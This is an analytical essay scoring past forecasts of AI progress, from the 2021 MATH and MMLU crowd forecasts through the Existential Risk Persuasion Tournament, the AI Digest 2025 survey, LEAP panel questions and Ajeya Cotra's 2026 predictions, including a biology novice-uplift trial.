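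The 2021 forecasts for later years were also too low, but by a shrinking proportion:

| Date | MATH forecast from 2021 | Best score | Share of gain foreseen, in points | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% | 26% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 22% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at most 51% | at most 49% |

The last result is a minimum because it dates from 1 January 2025, when Metaculus resolved a question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, at 94.8%. The ceiling at 100% helps the forecasters in the last row, but it can't fully explain the rise in the share, which also appears in log-odds. The crowd expected progress to start slowly and speed up, but the biggest jump came in the first year. It expected AI to pass 50% around the middle of 2025, three years after it actually did.

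A simple correction could not have fixed this. In June 2022 the actual gain was 7.5 times the expected gain. Applying the same multiple to the gain expected by June 2023 would have predicted an impossible score of 112%.

### The second year

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the crowd in 2021, when he found its forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high. In July 2022 he published his own distributions for June 2023. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a model that OpenAI had built on GPT-4. That was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below his median. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th percentile, slightly above his median. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date were similar, and he judged them a little better than his.

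Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month, because their contest closed in mid-August, but they still missed badly on MMLU. Their July median of 72.5% implied a gain of 5 points from the starting score of 67.5%, about a quarter of the actual gain. On MATH they did much better than the year before, and the result fell within their range.

This is a rare case of roughly the same crowd answering the same two questions a year apart, and the changes went in opposite directions. The MMLU record rose by about 18 points in the first year and 19 in the second, but the share of the gain that forecasters predicted fell from 41% to about 26%, so the speed of progress does not explain the miss. One participant suspected that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI than other forecasters, and that the site's display of current scores had lowered their forecasts.

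The same participant had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. So some of what seemed unpredictable to outsiders was already known at one company.

Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so we can check whether he was right by luck. For MATH he had listed likely sources of improvement, such as more training data on mathematics and better ways of prompting a model to reason in steps. He could easily imagine these adding 14 points, and the record rose by 19. Most of these improvements happened, although he had expected only some of them to. He had forgotten that new models would be not only larger but also trained on more data overall, and that a new model might have less specialised training than the old record holder. His forecast was good partly because he had allowed for things he hadn't thought of.

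Planned Obsolescence concluded that machine-learning researchers had become better at anticipating these benchmarks while superforecasters continued to underestimate them. There is little evidence that researchers improved. Almost no written predictions by researchers exist from 2021, and Steinhardt based his belief that they would have done worse than Hypermind's crowd mainly on conversations and his own surprise. The researchers whose forecasts looked good in 2023 had volunteered to write down numbers, and some had a small financial incentive. Such volunteers may always have been better forecasters than their colleagues' informal remarks suggested.

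### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular risks, and asked them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

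By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

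| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The first three rows are for questions that ask for a number, so the probability given to the outcome depends on how wide a range counts as the outcome. Even an excellent forecaster can't put 100% on a narrow range, so a figure of 25% is not necessarily bad. Comparing the two groups within the same row is safer, and there the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability as the other group did.

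On MATH, the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%. They foresaw 67% of the gain from Minerva's 50.3% to the actual 94.8%, much more than the 13% to 22% that the Hypermind crowd foresaw in the first two years of its 2021 forecasts. The experts had the advantage of forecasting after the big jump. The superforecasters, who had missed that news, at first gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stages. At least one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating AI again.

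In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. This is a yes-or-no event, so the usual scores apply directly:

| Forecast | Brier, gold by 2025 | Brier, no gold | Log, gold by 2025 | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | −2.45 | −0.09 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | −3.77 | −0.02 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The superforecasters and the experts both scored far worse than an uninformed guess of 50% would have. Their Brier scores are similar, but their log scores differ by 1.3 because the superforecasters gave the event only about a quarter of the probability that the experts did.

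A single event can't establish that a forecast of 2.3% was unreasonable in 2022. Under the Brier rule, the forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected score, and the midpoint between 2.3% and the experts' forecast is about 5.5%. So anyone who now thinks the chance of a gold by 2025 was more than 5.5% should prefer the experts' forecast.

Forecasters also misjudged how much companies would spend. Planned Obsolescence noted in 2023 that both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Their forecast for 2024 was already wrong when *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* was published. It must have been too low, because the record cost of a training run can only go up. The experts had started with much higher figures, but discussion moved them in the wrong direction and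 they lowered their forecasts. The superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

The Metaculus tournament asked about chips and supercomputers, whereas this question was about how much money a company would spend on a single model. The two results therefore don't show that forecasters went from overestimating "compute" to underestimating it.

### Why simple rules did so well

Across all 38 resolved questions, the typical participant did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Participants did easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly as far below as the group's 3rd percentile.

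The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecaster. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the group to the 84th percentile. But there was only weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

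Much of this follows from the questions. Many were about things that change slowly, and a small invented example shows why this favours the rules. An index stands at 100, has been rising by one point a year, and reaches 101 a year later. Five people forecast 96, 99, 102, 105 and 108. The results are:

| Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 96 to 108 | 3.8 |
| Median of the five | 102 | 1 |
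| No change | 100 | 1 |
| Trend continues | 101 | 0 |

None of the five made an absurd forecast, but when the true value barely changes, almost any independent judgement adds noise that a mechanical rule avoids. The median forecast removes most of that noise and scores about as well as predicting "no change", but the trend line still scores better than both.

Other questions were about unlikely events, most of which didn't happen. If a "no change" rule gives 0% to a nuclear attack and a careful forecaster gives 3%, the rule scores 0 and the forecaster 0.0009 in every year without an attack. The rule will nearly always score better over a short period, but it gets the worst possible score in a year when an attack happens. A few years without such events therefore make the rule look better than it is.

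AI benchmark scores rose quickly in these years. A forecast of no change from Minerva's score would have missed the 94.8% on MATH by about 45 points, while the experts' median of 80% was 15 points too low. This gives the experts a skill of 67% against the no-change baseline. The overall result for 38 questions on several subjects therefore doesn't mean that people forecasting AI could have done as well by assuming no change.

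### Did the experts beat the superforecasters?

The experts gave more probability to the actual outcome on all four AI questions. If the groups were equally good and the questions were independent, one group or the other would come out ahead on all four about one time in eight. The result therefore doesn't prove that knowledge of AI matters more than general forecasting skill, though people often cite it as proof.

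The questions were also far from independent. Two were about competition mathematics, and better language models raised the scores on the other two as well. If the correlation between scores on any two of them was 0.5, the four questions carried as much information as 1.6 independent ones. A forecaster who expected faster AI progress than most people did would have won all four.

The experts may have been more optimistic about technology in general. They were also further from the truth than the superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slower than both groups forecast. An optimist can seem like an expert when a field moves quickly, but will forecast poorly when it doesn't. Separating optimism from knowledge would require AI questions on which progress was slower than expected, and there are none among these four.

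Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the outcome as parity, with both groups underestimating AI progress. The record supports only the narrower claim that superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than experts did in 2022.

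Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust, since its correlations with their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A question that resolves in 2030 will further test the disagreement about AI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

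## Scoring the one-year forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI had seen crowds badly underestimate benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of a new crowd. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked people what AI would have achieved by 31 December 2025. The survey had 11 optional questions: five on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were, one on revenue and one on public concern. The organisers had 421 respondents after filtering the data.

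The respondents were an unusual group. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, found that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, whereas the median in the large expert survey mentioned earlier was 2047. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

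### The benchmark forecasts

The five benchmarks test skills that are useful in AI research, some more directly than others:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The code that the AI starts with scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so scores above 1 are possible.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from GitHub, a site where developers share code.
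- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of gain foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
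| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, forecasters predicted a total gain of 133.5 points, or 84% of the actual gain of 159.7. They were much more accurate than the Hypermind crowd, which predicted only 13% of the gain on MATH and 41% of the gain on MMLU for June 2022. Measuring gains in log-odds makes little difference, except on SWE-bench Verified, where the predicted gain rises from 127% to 144% of the actual gain.

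Two of the results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. A July update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and the organisers also revised its final score from 66.3% to 72.6%. With the earlier figure, the share of gain foreseen would be 85%.

More than a third of those who answered each benchmark question also gave an 80% interval. The result fell inside 87% of these intervals for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The overall figure is 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected with good calibration and a big improvement on the overconfident crowds of earlier years. But these 684 intervals cover only five outcomes, so one more surprise as large as Cybench would have made the same people look overconfident.

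### A new model in the middle of the survey

Three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that did much better than its predecessors on some of these tests. On FrontierMath the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The organisers updated the reference scores in the survey, so the shares can also be calculated from the higher starting points:

| Benchmark | Starting score after o3 | Share from original start | Share from higher start |
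|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 94% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 127% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% (no o3 score) | 57% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% (no o3 score) | 74% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 98% | 96% |

Only SWE-bench Verified changes much, and the total share for the four percentage benchmarks falls from 84% to 78%. This makes o3 seem unimportant, but the median combines people who had seen the announcement with people who hadn't. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast before o3 and 275 afterwards. (AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that helped to run the survey.)

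Both groups' FrontierMath forecasts were well off. The median before the announcement was about 30 points too low, which puts it near 10%, a score o3 had passed before 2025 began. The median afterwards was about 10 points too high, or roughly 50%. Measured from the score each group could see, the first group predicted between a fifth and a quarter of the actual gain, and the second predicted a gain about 1.6 times as large as the actual one. The combined median of 40% was nearly perfect because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

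People who forecast after o3 was announced probably did better overall. A member of AI Futures Project's staff came 41st on the leaderboard and 8th among those who had forecast before the announcement. The top 41 therefore included 8 of the earlier forecasters, or 6% of their group, and 33 of the later ones, or 12% of theirs. But Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, submitted answers a week before the announcement and came third. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

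### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents called the test hard without extrapolating from past scores. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

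The survey may have contributed to the forecasters' error by giving the best score as 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later discovered that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had expected the same 27-point gain from 45%, they would have predicted 72% and halved their error.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Respondents argued that programming suits reasoning models, that companies work hard to raise their scores on this test, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start climbing steeply. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Flawed questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since separate analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's own runs.

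A misleading starting score may again be part of the explanation. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 counted the best of five attempts at each problem, whereas the survey question allowed only one. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%, so anyone who started from 71.7% began almost 10 points too high. The AI 2027 scenario, also from AI Futures Project, started from 72% and overshot as well. It forecast 85% for mid-2025, but the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives the actual best as 74.5%.

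### Revenue and public concern

The revenue question covered the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The predicted gain from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was 44% of the actual gain in dollars, or 66% in doublings. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result, the lowest share for any question.

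Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, only two clearly mistook annualized revenue for total revenue in 2025, which would be much lower. Nine clearly meant annualized revenue, and the rest did not make clear which they meant. Cotra misread the question, but this did not affect her forecast of about $17 billion because she had multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate.

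The starting figure was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the combined total was about $6.4 billion. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives OpenAI's own figures as $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025, which would make the combined starting figure slightly higher. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Starting from $6.4 billion, that growth rate gives a forecast of about $22 billion, which reduces the error by 40%.

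The other 60% came from faster growth than expected. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. Forecasters had expected a little more than another tripling.

They could have done better by extrapolating the revenue figures in the survey. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and at that pace it would have reached $18 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's had grown tenfold in 15 months, and another year at that pace would have taken it from $1 billion to about $6 billion. The total is almost $25 billion, still too low but much closer than $16 billion. This method is easier to choose in hindsight, and it relies on just two figures for each company. OpenAI's revenue had barely risen between June and August 2024,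 so a cautious forecaster had some reason to expect a slowdown.

But forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. The pollster Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and around 0.4% had been giving answers that it classifies as "advancement of computers/technology". The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Because the actual figure barely moved, the error of about 1.4 percentage points is more informative here than the share of the gain that forecasters predicted.

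A few respondents forecast more than 5%, some because they expected job losses or worries about AI safety to alarm the public. Monthly figures from Gallup (2026) show that the category never rose above 1% between January and July 2026, so these forecasts weren't just slightly early. The measure is crude, though, because a person can be quite worried about AI and still name inflation or immigration as the country's biggest problem.

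### OpenAI's risk categories

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy for tracking whether its models could help to cause severe harm. The 2023 version rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before taking account of safeguards. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025:

| Risk and change in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
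|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Unresolved | none |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question. The biological question raised the average, which would have been 0.12 if that question had resolved No.

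In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its framework for rating model risks, dropping persuasion and redefining the biological category. The next month, Binksmith and colleagues said they would mark both affected questions as ambiguous. They later resolved the biological question as Yes because OpenAI had begun to rate models as "High" under the new definition, which covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

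The first was ChatGPT Agent, as Fortune (2025) reported in July. But OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that it was taking a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition. It used the same wording for GPT-5. The question therefore measured when OpenAI would decide to take this precaution, under a rule that it had rewritten halfway through the year.

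Respondents who thought a "High" rating unlikely doubted that models could develop novel threats or give non-experts much help. Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong about the help to non-experts, which goes further than OpenAI's own statement. By the end of the summer, researchers had directly tested how much models help non-experts.

### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 for the last two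 weeks, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

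Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the trial before the results came in:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successful novices in the AI group instead of four, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many would finish. It is less clear whether they overestimated the effect of AI, because their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for a typical task.

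Yet forecasters had made the opposite mistake about AI's performance on a written test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who took this result to mean that AI would soon make novices competent in the laboratory would have been badly wrong about the trial a few months later.

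Forecasters seem to have treated the two outcomes as more closely linked than they were. In the earlier study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, but the 77 people who forecast the trial still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar disaster in 2028. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, the difference suggests that people's estimates of how they would react to a benchmark result are a poor guide to what forecasters believe once the result is known.

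The trial's outcome was lower than expected, which was not the case for any AI question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This time the more optimistic experts, the virologists, were further off than the superforecasters. This fits the suspicion that the experts' earlier advantage came partly from optimism, but it is only one trial, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

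### Had forecasters learned since 2022?

In the survey, forecasters no longer underestimated every capability benchmark, and their intervals were about the right width. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, but the participants had also changed, so the improvement could have other causes.

The 2025 forecasts improved on those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly because they looked only about a year ahead. The shorter horizon doesn't explain the improvement on the Hypermind contest, whose first forecasts had a similar horizon.

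The respondents were also more optimistic about AI than almost any earlier crowd. If progress in 2025 was fast, optimists would have done well without having learned anything. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmarks, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so there is no sign that more optimism helped within this crowd. This is a limited test, because 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, which left few real sceptics for comparison.

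The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate only because errors cancelled out, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that forecasters have learned. Like MATH in 2021, FrontierMath began with very low scores that then jumped. People who forecast before o3 predicted about a fifth of the gain, hardly better than the Hypermind crowd. Their low forecasts were offset by a second group, who had seen the jump and expected too large a further gain. RE-Bench is better evidence of skill because the forecast was close and the starting score hardly changed during the survey, but it is a single benchmark with an incomplete result.

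Even if the crowd had become good at one-year benchmark forecasts, that would be little evidence that its longer-term beliefs are accurate. AI Futures Project notes that the benchmark results would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. But people who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks at least as well, so the results support later dates equally.

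## Checking the forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers, so a different mix of people may answer each year. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question a chosen group repeatedly. The panel started in June 2025, and the institute plans monthly rounds, called waves, through 2028.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by the third wave. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The organisers looked for experts a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to the largest models and staff at well-known policy institutes.

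Some groups of experts were more likely to take part than others. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly change. But weighting can't show whether the lab employees who declined would have forecast differently from those who joined, which matters because lab employees sometimes know about results months before anyone else.

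Each wave has five or six questions. Panellists see background data and the resolution rules before they forecast, and for most numeric questions they give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year. Extra prizes reward accuracy, which the organisers measure with proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

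The organisers resolve some questions with outside data and others by polling the panel. One question depends on whether most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, so panellists who answer it are partly forecasting each other's opinions.

### Two short-run forecasts from the panel

Many of LEAP's questions run to 2030 or 2040, but panellists have also made forecasts for the end of 2026. In late 2025 the organisers asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The best score for 2026 can't be lower than that, so the 2026 forecast was much too low, and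 AI reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

The scores are coarse because the set was small. According to a reader's comment under the article, it contained only 15 problems, and the best earlier models had solved one each. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts predicted roughly a quarter of the gain. Luck could account for some of the error, because a model that solves a third of such problems on average would still solve two or fewer out of 15 about 8% of the time.

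The second forecast concerns METR's 80% time horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

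The record had already passed the public's forecast, but not the other two. Measured in doublings, it had risen in 18 days by almost nine-tenths of the increase experts expected by the end of December. Even if the horizon then doubled only every seven months, it would pass both remaining forecasts by mid-June.

The panel seems to have misjudged the speed of progress. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the long-run average for the 50% horizon. Progress had been much faster in 2025, when that horizon doubled about every 135 days. A forecaster who continued the 2025 pace would have predicted 5.6 hours.

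### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, published a new set in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Her numeric forecasts for the end of the year were:

| Quantity | Starting level | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours |
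| Top score on the ECI | 154 | 169 | not given |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

Cotra based her forecast of 24 hours on the trend since 2019, in which the time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year. Another year at that rate would take it from about five hours to just under 20. She added a few hours because the trend might have sped up.

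Other forecasters expected something similar. In a February snapshot of *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, traders put the chance of a horizon above 20 hours at 53% and above 24 hours at 34%, so Cotra expected a slightly longer horizon than the traders did. In an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, the average probability was 68% for more than 16 hours and 29% for more than 32.

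Then METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic had released it two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the previous record holder. At the pace in Cotra's forecast, a rise that large would have taken more than six months. The estimate had a very wide margin of error, so Cotra, who had by then joined METR, also looked at the individual tasks. The test suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Planned Obsolescence (2026) concluded that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after another ten months of progress.

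Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. Her January range had topped out at 40 hours, with a 20% chance of anything higher. After a month of news, her central estimate was far into the tail of that forecast. The January forecast has not yet been scored as an error and may never be, because Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write enough long tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year. The METR staff in the poll also saw this risk, and on average they gave the market around a 60% chance of resolving without ambiguity.

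*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes another forecaster's surprise at about the same time. Its author had expected AI progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but by spring expected it to be a good deal faster. The largest error concerned software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. The author had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but raised that estimate to around 20 times, and possibly much more.

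An AI system can write tests for its own program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for a very long time. Individual mistakes matter less because the tests catch many of them. In the author's trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code quality was low. Its judgement on tasks that are hard to check was still poor and was improving more slowly. A forecaster could therefore be right about AI's average ability but badly wrong about a particular task.

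### Ten yes-or-no forecasts

Cotra had also chosen two tasks in each of five areas. She was about 80% confident that AI would be able to do the easier one by the end of 2026 and about 20% confident about the harder one. In August Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed all ten, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. This was the position on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
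|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
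| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, both kinds of game task were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track.

Cotra's probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by 31 December, four easier ones and one harder one. By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so about three successes should have come by then if successes arrive at an even rate. Cotra counted three, or four with the mathematics paper, so the count alone doesn't show that progress was faster than she forecast. She concluded that it was faster from how decisively AI completed some tasks and how close it seemed on others. For example, several AI systems got perfect scores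 at the Olympiad, when one solution to the hardest problem would have been enough.

Cotra's forecast about the mathematics paper is hard to judge because AI had done the mathematics but perhaps not the writing. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. But when Cotra said on X that AI had beaten her forecast, several people replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. She decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit".

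Some of Cotra's forecasts may turn out too high. She gave the birthday party an 80% chance and thought AI already had all the necessary skills, but she knew of no case where it had organised one from start to finish. Her forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's top problem looked high, since Gallup's figure never rose above 1% between January and July. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and she thinks such tasks are also easier for AI. The ten tasks therefore probably give too favourable a picture of AI's progress on everyday work.

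### Mathematics

Mathematics produced the year's biggest surprises. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, when LEAP's organisers asked how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

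The first two medians are close to what we would expect from the historical record alone. One solution in 25 years implies about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The match may be a coincidence, since the panellists reasoned in many different ways, but many of those with low forecasts cited the historical record. Others argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI couldn't produce, and that Olympiad questions were a poor guide because gifted teenagers solve them in an afternoon.

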